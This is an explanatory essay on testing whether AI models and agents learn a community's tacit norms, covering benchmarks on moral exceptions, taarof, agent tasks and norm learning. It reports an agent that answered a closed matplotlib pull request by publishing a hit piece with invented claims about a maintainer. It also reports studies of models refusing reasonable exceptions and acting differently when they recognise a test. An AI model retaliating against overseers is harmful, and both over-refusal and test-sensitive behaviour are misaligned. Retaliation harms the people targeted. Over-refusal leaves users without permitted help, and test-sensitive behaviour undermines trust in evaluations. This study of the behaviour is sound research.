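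Voice can matter much more when the question is about blame. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with several rewrites of those posts. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about what chance would produce given that the models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time on identical text. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's language, flipped 24.3%. These retellings changed both the narration and the forum's jargon, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

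An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model changes its answer to an unchanged case before she attributes a change to the voice. She also needs to check that the rewrites kept the facts. Two outside models compared a sample of Priest's rewrites with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, so the frequency of such changes is uncertain. The answers were still unstable on rewrites that neither model had flagged.

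Members should write the voice-swapped versions if possible, because a model's idea of how a bicycle mechanic sounds could be second-hand. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a language model wrote sentences in two Nigerian varieties of English, and two native speakers checked them. Even so, the paper cautions that such sentences reflect what a model has absorbed about a variety.

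### How large the gap is

Suppose regulars of the invented forum drop their bluntness in 90 of 100 crash cases, and the model does so in 35 of 100 separate ones. Regulars who see the model's replies without the posts accept 95% of them as the forum's voice. The voice score suggests that the model is nearly one of them, but the gap in how it handles the exception is 55 points. An approximate 95% interval for that gap is

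0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.55 ± 0.11

or about 44 to 66 points. With only 20 cases on each side, the same rates would give an interval of roughly 30 to 80. Even that would show a real gap, but it wouldn't tell a developer whether the model misses a third of the exceptions that regulars make or nearly all of them.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the model got vaguer crash reports than the members did, some of the gap would come from the cases, so the evaluator should assign cases at random. She could instead give the same cases to both the members and the model, which removes this problem but requires a formula for paired data.

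### When the model never breaks a prohibition

Now suppose the evaluator asks the model about 100 cracked forks and it never calls one safe. If its true rate of breaches is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials the bound is 2.95%, so the true failure rate could still be about 3% even after a perfect score. To lower the bound to 1%, she needs 299 trials (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up).

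| Trials without a breach | Highest plausible rate | Bad replies this allows per 1,000 fork questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

If she finds one breach, she will need 473 trials in total to support the same 1% bound. She should fix the number of trials in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the record looks good will eventually get a good record.

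The trials also have to differ, because asking about one photograph 299 times mostly shows how the model handles that photograph. Her cases should vary the part, the crack and the person posting, and should include people who plead for a yes.

Each test case with a cracked fork should be paired with one where regulars would say "ride it", such as a frame with scratched paint. Otherwise, a model could pass by telling everyone to stop riding.

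A model may also obey a norm only because the norm matches its default behavior. Jacniacki and Bilski controlled for this in *SCENE* (2026), a benchmark of simulated group chats, by including groups with opposite norms. Averaged over six models, compliance was 99% where the group expected informal address and 64% where it expected formal address. If they had tested only the informal groups, the models would have seemed to be adapting well to the group. Most assistants are probably cautious about cracked forks anyway, so passing the fork test shows that a model is safe on this point but is weak evidence that it learned the norm from the forum.

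### Taarof, where polite replies can be wrong

Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in Iran, in which people often say something other than what they mean. If a taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Replying "That's very kind, thank you so much!" would sound courteous, but it would be wrong because it accepts the offer.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested language models on 450 such scenarios. Each described a place, the two people's roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model had to reply. The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native Persian speakers reviewed it. About 70% of the scenarios called for taarof, and in the rest it would have been out of place. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline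 at first, but a chief executive should accept when an employee offers a traditional drink from his own culture.

These two scenarios are not quite matched cases, since the roles and the meaning of the drink both change. But including both kinds shows whether a model knows when the ritual applies. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people:

| Who replied | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
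|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the culture. The native speakers' 81.8% is the fair target, though it comes from only 11 people. The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

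A standard politeness measure did not detect the problem. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran a politeness classifier on the replies of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the expectation where taarof was called for. The usual mistakes were accepting an offer without first refusing, accepting a compliment, and asking for something directly, all of which can be polite in English.

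Translating the scenarios into Persian changed none of their facts, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The model could evidently follow much of the ritual but often didn't in English. When a change of language or voice changes a model's decision, it may be cueing knowledge the model already has.

The researchers also wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in one person's gender, which shouldn't have changed the expected reply. GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the other speaker was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. Its stated reason for insisting on paying was sometimes that men should pay, so it gave some correct answers for the wrong reason. Without the matched scenarios, those answers would have counted as evidence that the model knew taarof.

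Training Llama 3 on pairs of good and bad replies raised its accuracy on held-out scenarios from 37.2% to 79.5% where the ritual of taarof was expected. Accuracy on the other scenarios rose from 63% to 70%, a difference of about two scenarios, so the model had not simply started refusing every offer.

### Moral exceptions from 2022 to 2026

Most research on exceptions concerns general moral rules and policies rather than one group's tacit norms, but its methods can be applied to those norms too. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 148 short cases about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't jump into the pool with a big splash at an imaginary summer camp. The cases varied in who would benefit, who would suffer, and whether the act defeated the purpose of the rule. Of the people asked, 88% would let a diabetic who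 urgently needed sugar cut in line, but only 5% would let someone do so because their flight left in three hours.

The models of the time did badly. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, got 64% of the cases right, but a program that always answered "no" would have got 61%. Nearly all of InstructGPT's errors came from sticking to the rule, while some older models allowed almost everything. Prompting InstructGPT to consider the rule's purpose and the harm of breaking it made its errors less one-sided, but raised its accuracy only to 66%.

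DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) later varied the size of the violation. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, they gave 303 people and 13 models six policies, each with ten levels of violation. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92% of people bought it. People also approved most deliveries 0.01 miles outside the permitted area and refused most that were 15 miles outside. The models usually refused regardless of the size of the violation. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of policy and level, and less often than Google's Gemini models in 48.

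A series of levels like this is more informative than a single pair because it shows where members draw the line. On the invented forum, the series might run from a scuffed elbow to a rider who can't remember the crash. The 303 people weren't staff of any shop or delivery firm, so the results show only that models were stricter than ordinary people. A particular company might well want them to be.

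In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether facts move models and people by similar amounts. They added one piece of context to moral dilemmas, for instance by turning a stranger into a relative, and measured the change in the model's probability of breaking the rule. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 points more willing to break it. People shifted most when the case involved someone close to them, while most models shifted more when the wording spelled out the benefits.

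A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its answers shifted as theirs did. One small model agreed with them on only 35% of the original cases but had some of the highest correlations with their shifts. The rankings of individual models are unreliable, however, because the human survey covered only 20 scenarios, and a correlation of 0.4 across that many is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.72. The method is still sound, and an evaluator should compare how a model's judgment changes between two matched cases with how group members' judgments change.

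Where members are split, she should also compare how often they and the model give each answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which models gave almost deterministic answers to dilemmas that divided people. If 60% of regulars would ask about a scuffed elbow, a model that asks every time gives the majority's answer more consistently than the group does.

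The largest recent test is by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*. They used a language model to help write 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair and properly applied. Others were unjust, came from someone with no right to impose them, or deserved an exception. Across 18 model configurations, models helped with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules and 24.6% of the rest. When users had a compelling reason to break a valid rule, the models helped 22.7% of the time.

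The test needs the fair rules to distinguish a discriminating model from a permissive one. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests that deserved help, more than any other model, but also with 33.5% of those that didn't. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive but not more discriminating. Whether it is more discriminating depends somewhat on the measure. Grok 4's gap of 24.5 points is slightly larger than the overall gap of about 20, but its odds of helping rose less than threefold when help was deserved, compared with more than sevenfold for all configurations pooled. Any report should give both rates, because the choice of summary measure can change the conclusion.

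In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but declined anyway, much like the models that gave relationship advice. The reverse can also happen. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The paper treats this as a weakness of tests that check only whether outputs are acceptable. The evaluator should therefore score what a reply does separately from the considerations it mentions.

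### Wording that gives the answer away

A model can pass a test case without knowing the norm if the case makes the relevant fact too obvious. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise moral tests for relying on scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features. "I was badly hurt in a crash, and my wheel is bent" has this flaw, because real posters mention the crash in passing, if at all.

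A model can also learn to react to a particular word. Jin and colleagues checked for this by measuring whether InstructGPT gave more similar answers to cases with more similar wording. The correlation was only 0.19 overall, but it was 0.90 among the cases about bathroom queues, where the model may have been responding largely to the wording.

On the invented forum, the evaluator can test whether the model is responding to the word "crashed" or to an actual accident. The post "My route app crashed and then I bent a wheel" uses the word but describes no accident, while "Woke up in a hedge with the bike on top of me" describes an accident without using the word. If the model treats only the first post as an accident, it hasn't learned the exception.

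She can also have someone who doesn't know the norm write the background to each case, as Jacniacki and Bilski did with a language model. She should finish the pairs before running the model, just as she does with the list of norms. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) did this with pairs of phrases that differed by only one to three tokens.

### A model that recognises the test

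A model may behave more carefully when a post looks like a test. Pattison and colleagues banned moral labels and academic phrasing from their cases and removed any case that a model might not take for a genuine request. Jacniacki and Bilski never told the models that they were in a benchmark. These precautions make a test less obvious, but neither study establishes that the models failed to recognize it.

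One check is to mix the invented posts with real ones and ask forum members, or a separate copy of the model, to pick out the fakes. If the tested model makes exceptions much more often in the obvious fakes than in the convincing ones, it may be reacting to the test. The few real crash threads can also help here, as can watching an agent during ordinary work.

### A model judge with the same blind spot

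Evaluators often use a second language model to grade the replies because the group's members don't have time to read thousands of them, but that model may not have learned the norm either. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem and instead tests whether a model identifies the same moral features when irrelevant details change. This test doesn't require a judge that has the right answers, but a model that overlooks the same relevant feature every time would still pass.

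Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4, the expected behaviour for each scenario, so it only had to check whether a reply matched. It agreed with human labels on 94% of 50 replies, so its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. GPT-4 also wrote some of the examples used to train Llama 3, so it may have scored that model's replies slightly too high.

A judge's reliability can vary by question. In *Blind Refusal*, the judge agreed closely with two human reviewers about whether a reply helped, but found discussion of the rule's merits more often than they did. The true share of refusals that discussed those merits is therefore probably lower than reported. Judges may also favour text from related models. Jacniacki and Bilski acknowledge this risk in their study, where one Gemini model judged another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded the model that wrote their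 rewrites from the group that judged them.

For the invented forum, the evaluator should choose a judge from a different developer, give it the members' expected answers, and have members grade a sample of the same replies. The sample should include many known breaches, some of them in a perfect forum voice, because when breaches are rare, a judge can miss them and still have a high rate of agreement with the members.

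She can then correct for the judge's errors. Suppose a model judge, rather than the members, had counted 35 replies out of 100 as dropping their bluntness. On the sample that members graded, the judge correctly identifies 95% of the replies that drop it, but also wrongly counts 20% of those that don't. If the true share is t, then 0.95t + 0.20(1 − t) = 0.35, so t is 0.20. The tested model would have made the exception in about 20 cases, and the gap between it and the regulars would be 70 points instead of 55.

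## Testing what an agent does on ordinary tasks

Matched cases test what a model writes in reply to a post. An agent also acts, and its actions could break a norm that it can state correctly.

Suppose the evaluator asks the agent whether it should discuss a bent wheel before finding out if the rider is hurt. Most models would probably say no. She then tells it to clear the 40 oldest unanswered threads, one of which mentions a crash in its fourth sentence. The agent gives good advice about the wheel and marks the thread as solved without asking whether the rider is hurt.

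### Why a right answer isn't enough

Her question made the norm easy to apply because it alerted the agent that injuries were relevant, and answering correctly took no extra work. During the task, the instruction mentions only the backlog, so the agent has to notice the crash itself. Following the norm also takes extra work, because the agent has to ask, wait for a reply and come back to the thread.

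PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, found this gap for unstated rules about sharing information. Models were better at answering questions about such rules than at following them as agents. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but an evaluator can still use the comparison. On the invented forum, she might give the agent access to a private message in which a rider tells the moderators that he has epilepsy, and ask for a public summary of his thread. She would ask a separate copy of the agent whether it may repeat such messages in public. If the second copy says no but the first mentions the epilepsy, ignorance of the norm doesn't explain the disclosure.

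### Designing the task

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built a benchmark of this kind for agents that plan from images of simulated homes and streets. Adapted to the invented forum, their conditions for a valid scenario are roughly these:

1. The agent can complete the task either with or without breaking the norm. It can clear a thread about a bent wheel whether or not it asks about injuries.
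2. The instruction doesn't mention the norm.
3. The evidence that the norm applies is somewhere the agent will see it, such as in the post it has to answer.
4. Keeping the norm requires a different action, such as asking first and leaving the thread open until the rider replies.
5. The evaluator can judge separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept the norm.

Zhao and colleagues also stored a sequence of actions for each scenario that satisfied both requirements, which proved the task was possible. A regular on the invented forum could do the same by working through each thread by hand. The evaluator should run the test on a private copy of the forum, with a helper playing the riders, so that no real person gets bad advice.

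As with written replies, she should score what the agent does, not the reasons it gives. In NormAct, the agent briefly explained its reasoning for each planned action, but the explanation didn't count towards the score. Even the right words may not be enough, because an agent could write "You hurt? Hit your head?" just as a regular would and close the thread in the same step, before the rider can answer.

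### Scoring the forum's agent

Suppose the evaluator prepares 100 threads that mention a crash. The task succeeds if the rider gets a correct answer about the bike and the agent marks the thread as solved. The agent keeps the norm if it doesn't discuss the bike until it has asked about injuries and had a reply. She runs the same threads with three different instructions, and these are the invented results:

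| Instruction | Task done | Norm kept | Both | Done, norm broken | Norm kept, not done | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear these threads" | 90 | 30 | 25 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, plus "follow the forum's customs" | 88 | 55 | 46 | 42 | 9 | 3 |
| The same, plus "ask about injuries before discussing the bike" | 80 | 85 | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 |

The first row matters most because an ordinary user won't mention the norm. A developer who measured only task completion would see a 90% success rate, even though the agent broke the norm in 65 of those 90 threads.

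The norm score can also mislead. An agent that never replied would keep this norm in all 100 threads, because it would never discuss a bike. In 17 of the third row's threads, the agent kept the norm but didn't finish the job, perhaps because it asked about injuries and never returned to the thread.

The evaluator also has to count the threads where the agent both completed the task and kept the norm, since she can't work that out from the two separate scores. If the agent succeeds on a share s of tasks and keeps the norm on a share c, the share where it does both can be anywhere from max(0, s + c − 1) to the smaller of s and c. With scores of 80% and 85%, the range is 65% to 80%.

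### NormAct's results

Zhao and colleagues wrote 550 scenarios, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The norms included using the crosswalk, waiting in a queue, staying out of private bedrooms and returning a borrowed mop. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was given a first-person view of the scene and chose from a fixed set of actions.

When the instruction gave only the goal, the agents achieved it in 67.4% of trials, kept the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. When they achieved the goal, they therefore kept the norm only about 30% of the time. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised the share of trials in which they did both to 34.5%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 50.6%.

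The gain from stating the rule doesn't show that the agents already knew it, because the instruction had just told them. The broad reminder is better evidence, since the agents had to supply the rule themselves. Zhao and colleagues also tried other kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro alone:

| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the goal | Goal achieved | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
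| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint from a small model that had seen the scene | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Describing the relevant facts to the agent, such as that several people were already standing in line, helped almost as much as stating the rule. Gemini could evidently often work out what to do once the queue was pointed out. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failing to find the relevant evidence in a scene is a greater obstacle than lacking general knowledge of norms.

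That is probably right, but some of the descriptions included more than facts. The one for private rooms included the instruction to "consider whether you should enter", which comes close to stating the norm. The weak result for the database is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether the five norms it returned were relevant to the scene.

### How the agents failed

A separate classifier assigned one main cause to each failure. This table shows each cause as a share of all trials, averaged over the three models. The third row is the remainder.

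| Cause of failure | Goal only | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't identify the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Kept the norm at the expense of the goal, or the reverse | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| Misread the scene, or didn't turn the norm into an action | 25.6% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| All failures | 79.7% | 65.5% | 49.4% |

Without help, the agents failed mostly because they didn't identify the norm. Once they had the rule, they most often had trouble following it while also achieving the goal. One task was to ask somebody for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised the share of trials in which the agent didn't interrupt from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share in which it also got directions politely fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule, the agent interrupted nobody but didn't complete the task.

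Results varied widely between tasks. Without help, no agent returned a shared object or washed a dish it had used. Stating the rule raised these rates to 50.0% and 42.7%, respectively. Both norms require another action after the agent has achieved its stated goal, but a scenario ended as soon as the agent judged its task complete. An agent whose goal was to eat some bread, for example, may have stopped once it had eaten the bread. Some of the zero rates may therefore come from taking the instruction literally rather than from ignoring a norm during the task, though a person who lent the agent an object would still want it back.

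Stating the rule for crossing the road barely raised compliance, from 37.3% to 38.7%. The agents almost certainly knew the rule, so they presumably had trouble seeing where the crosswalk was or planning a route over it.

The scores seem fairly reliable. Most came from fixed checks on the agents' actions. For four tasks, a language model interpreted what the agents said, and a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring on 238 of 240 sampled outputs. However, the scenarios were short and simulated, and each model attempted each one only once per condition. The researchers chose the norms and don't claim they are universal. They are also very common norms, so NormAct doesn't test whether an agent can pick up an arbitrary one on the spot.

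### When an instruction depends on a norm

An agent may need to know a norm just to understand what it is being asked to do. Someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug probably wants a clean one if they are serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) tests this with SNIC, a set of 9,000 written scenes.

The researchers started with 120 scenes and had 210 people read requests and pick the object they thought the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the answer they expected got the most votes or tied for the most, then generated the 9,000 scenes by varying details such as the type of object. Each scene came with one of seven norms, such as serving with clean items, or one of two conflicts between norms.

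Twelve mostly small models from 2024 and 2025 chose the expected object 45% of the time on average when they had only the description. Adding a precise formal version of the scene barely changed the average (44%). When the researchers also listed the norms, the average rose to 71%. GPT-4.1 rose from 60% with the formal version to 99.6% when it also had the norms.

Abrams and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lacked strong knowledge of implicit norms but could follow norms they were given. The results support the second claim well for the better models, but the first is less certain because people often didn't give the expected answer either. Across the 51 scenes the researchers kept, people picked only the expected object in 50% of responses and picked it along with others in another 34%. Agreement between people was close to chance for several norms. A model's score of 57%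 on such requests may therefore reflect real ambiguity, and the list of norms may have indicated which reading the researchers intended.

So a low score on SNIC doesn't by itself show that a model understands norms less well than people do. The more useful lesson for an agent is when to ask about an unclear request. If a moderator of the invented forum tells the agent to "clean up the crash thread", he probably wants it to delete the spam and leave the rider's replies alone. If the regulars can't agree on what he meant, the agent should ask before it deletes anything. An evaluator should count asking as a success in those cases, which SNIC's single-step design can't do.

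### The matplotlib case

Benchmarks like NormAct stop after a few steps, but in February 2026 an agent spent days contributing to real software projects. One of its contributions led to a public attack on a volunteer.

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. On 10 February, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) to make a few of its operations faster, according to the copy kept in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. Willison (2026) noted that the pull request addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision.

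Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the request because the issue was for human contributors. The project required a human in the loop for new code who could show that they understood the change. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It called him a gatekeeper protecting his "little fiefdom" and asked whether projects were going to "evaluate code on its merits". Shambaugh writes that the agent also searched his record of contributions for signs of hypocrisy and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

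The post argued that a project should judge the code and not the person who wrote it, an argument many open-source contributors would recognise. It persuaded some readers. Shambaugh's impression, which he gives in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

But the argument left out the purpose of the issue, which was to let a beginner learn how to contribute. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change. Judging the code on its merits wouldn't have helped the agent anyway, because the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine.

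### How much the operator directed

The pull request, its closure and the post are all public. People still dispute whether someone told the agent to write the post.

The account's activity is the best independent evidence. Shambaugh found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent the software an instruction during those eight hours.

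The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in a later instalment, "The Operator Came Forward". The operator claims to have sent mostly short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and to have neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it went up. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but given the rest of the statement, "did" is probably a slip for "did not".

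The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. Its instructions include having strong opinions, not "stand[ing] down" when right, and supporting free speech. It also includes the line "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule". If the file is genuine, the agent broke a stated norm by behaving like this. The operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared, and the agent may have written some of them, since OpenClaw agents can edit this file.

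Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human only pretended to be an agent. These estimates are careful, but they come from one person, who was the target of the post. He supports the first explanation with the speed of the posts, their machine-like style and the lack of further attacks. The points against it are that nobody can verify who the operator is, there are no logs beyond the public activity, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

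### Which norms were written down

The agent's request and post conflicted with several norms, some better documented than others. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, in the version packaged with release 3.10.1, told people who used AI tools to make sure they understood the changes and could explain them, and to be wary of posting AI-generated comments. It did not mention agents.

A stricter version of matplotlib's policy existed by 23 February, when Golin (2026) copied it into an email proposing that another project adopt it. That version forbids posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. It isn't clear whether matplotlib had published this clause by 10 February, so the agent may or may not have broken a written ban.

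The norm about beginners' issues was partly tacit. The older guide described such issues as particularly suited to new contributors but didn't say that others should leave them alone, though regular contributors had probably understood this for years. People had also said in the discussion of this issue, which the agent could have read, that it was for humans. Matplotlib later revised the guide to explain that these issues exist to bring newcomers into the community, and that maintainers will therefore close AI-generated pull requests for them.

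No written rule specifically prohibited publishing an attack on a maintainer who declines your code, but the project's code of conduct covers it in general terms by asking for respectful and professional behaviour. Shambaugh told the agent that the post would have been inappropriate in any context, with or without a written policy. This norm closely resembles the invented forum's prohibition about cracked forks, which members had no reason to state until someone broke it.

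### What one case can show

If the operator's account is true, the case shows that an agent with a fairly ordinary configuration can break a serious tacit prohibition during routine work, without anyone tricking it into ignoring its safety training. If the operator did direct the attack, the case still shows that the agent would carry it out, but it is much weaker evidence of what agents do when left alone.

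Neither version shows how often agents react this way when their code is declined. Nobody knows how many agents had code declined that month and simply moved on, and those agents wouldn't have made the news. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a second case, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. This makes the matplotlib case look less like a freak event, but it doesn't help much in estimating a rate, because both cases became public for being striking.

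The cause also can't be determined from this case. The operator switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which one wrote the post. To test whether the personality file was responsible, a researcher would have to run the same model on the same task many times with the file and many times without it.

The case does suggest testing how the agent responds to being overruled. The worst breach came after the maintainer had said no, so a test that ended when the agent submitted its code would have missed it. On the private copy of the invented forum, the evaluator could have a moderator reopen a thread that the agent had closed, or delete one of its replies with a curt explanation, and then record what the agent does for the next few hours. Some of the moderator's decisions should be mistaken, because the agent should be able to object to a bad decision, as members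 may. A regular would typically send the moderator a short, grumpy message and move on to the next thread.

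## Telling norm learning from copying in an unfamiliar community

An agent that waits its turn in a queue may only be applying a norm it learned in training. To find out whether it can learn a norm from a new group, testers need norms it can't have met before, and the simplest way to get them is to invent them.

Suppose regulars of the invented bicycle forum start every reply with the wheel size, as in "700c: clean the rotor", and ignore anyone who doesn't. Nothing in a model's training would lead it to guess this norm. If the model starts writing "700c:" after a week on the forum, it must have picked that up from the regulars.

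A model that includes the wheel size in its posts may still not have learned that this is a norm, because it could just be copying how the others write. To check, a tester can add a habit that nobody enforces. For example, one regular could end all his posts with "cheers", though people are no more likely to answer him because of it. A newcomer who copies everything will write both "700c:" and "cheers", while one who has worked out the norm will write "700c:" but may leave out "cheers".

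Normative competence is the ability to work out which behaviour a community enforces and to act accordingly. Over-imitation is copying behaviour that no norm requires.

### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare "silly rules". They argue that these rules still help a group by making its whole system of norms easier to read. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes their simulation, in which members became less confident that their group could enforce its important rules. Groups whose silly rules were a small enough burden kept up their population better. On the invented forum, crashes are rare, but the wheel size comes up in every reply, so a newcomer can see within an hour that the regulars enforce their norms.

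Real groups have dress codes and greeting rituals, so a test built on pointless rules is less artificial than it sounds. But many norms have a purpose, and knowing it helps a learner. A model that knows why a cracked fork is dangerous can guess that the same prohibition covers stems, while "700c:" gives it no basis for a similar guess. A model that fails to learn pointless rules might therefore still learn the fork prohibition.

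Researchers can also rule out prior knowledge without inventing arbitrary norms. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote group chats with more ordinary norms, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. They first gave a model the final message without the earlier demonstrations of the norm, and discarded the scenario if the model's reply already followed the norm. This keeps the norms realistic, but it only rules out norms that this one model follows by default.

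### What children copy

Psychologists first studied over-imitation in children, who often copy steps that clearly don't help with the task. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) summarise this research in *Reading the Room*. They favour the view that children copy a pointless step because they take it to be how the group does things, so over-imitation can be an early sign of normative competence. But children are selective. In a 2016 study that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost.

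A simple calculation shows why the cost matters. Let h be the probability that a habit is really a norm, L the loss from being shut out for breaking it, and c the cost of copying it. A newcomer who cares only about these should copy the habit when

h × L > c

Typing "cheers" takes a second, so copying it is sensible even if the newcomer thinks there is only a 5% chance that the forum requires it. When copying has so little downside, over-imitation doesn't show that a learner is confused. Testers have to either give copying a larger downside or ask the learner what it believes.

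### A debate with a hidden norm

Wynn and colleagues built a test of this kind from a debate between language models:

1. Two background agents, both running GPT-5 nano, know a hidden norm and always follow it. A newcomer, running the small open model Gemma 3 4B, doesn't know it.
2. All three answer a difficult multiple-choice question, then revise their answers over three rounds.
3. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, it receives the background agents' reasoning. If not, they answer "No response."
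4. This continues for 50 questions. The newcomer mostly watches at first, and takes part more and more often.

The newcomer has a reason to learn the norm, because reading the others' reasoning raises its score.

Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of the 48 norms, such as including a check mark or staying under 30 words, from an existing test of instruction following. The other ten used made-up words, such as "drendal" instead of "and".

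A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Its instructions didn't mention norms, but they included finding constructive ways to restart the discussion if other agents wouldn't engage.

The researchers then added what they call a normative module, which uses another model to edit the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

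- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the background agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal.
- Theory of Mind also guesses what each background agent believes the norm to be.

The modules helped considerably, but the results varied with the kind of norm:

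| What the norm required | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 60.8% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 41.8% |
| Controlling a feature of the whole message, such as its length | 31.7% |
| Replacing a word with a made-up one | 30.1% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17.2% |

The model inside the module mattered too. Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5%, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 nano.

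These rates are rough. The appendix text gives an average of 79% for the check-mark norm, but a table in the appendix gives 55%, perhaps because the averages cover different runs. The highest rate in that table, 66%, is for writing at least three paragraphs, which many answers would do anyway.

Low rates also don't always mean that the module failed to find the norm. Messages used the word "true" exactly twice only 5.9% of the time, but a model could know this rule and still miscount. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of starting messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the "zorbax" version only 1.6% of the time, although the two rules are equally hard to infer. The Contrastive module's editor also had an instruction to use "no special characters", which conflicts with every norm that requires a symbol.

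### Habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual background agents their own habits, drawn from the same list. No agent refused to answer a newcomer who didn't adopt these habits. Modules that followed the true norm better also copied more of the habits, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm.

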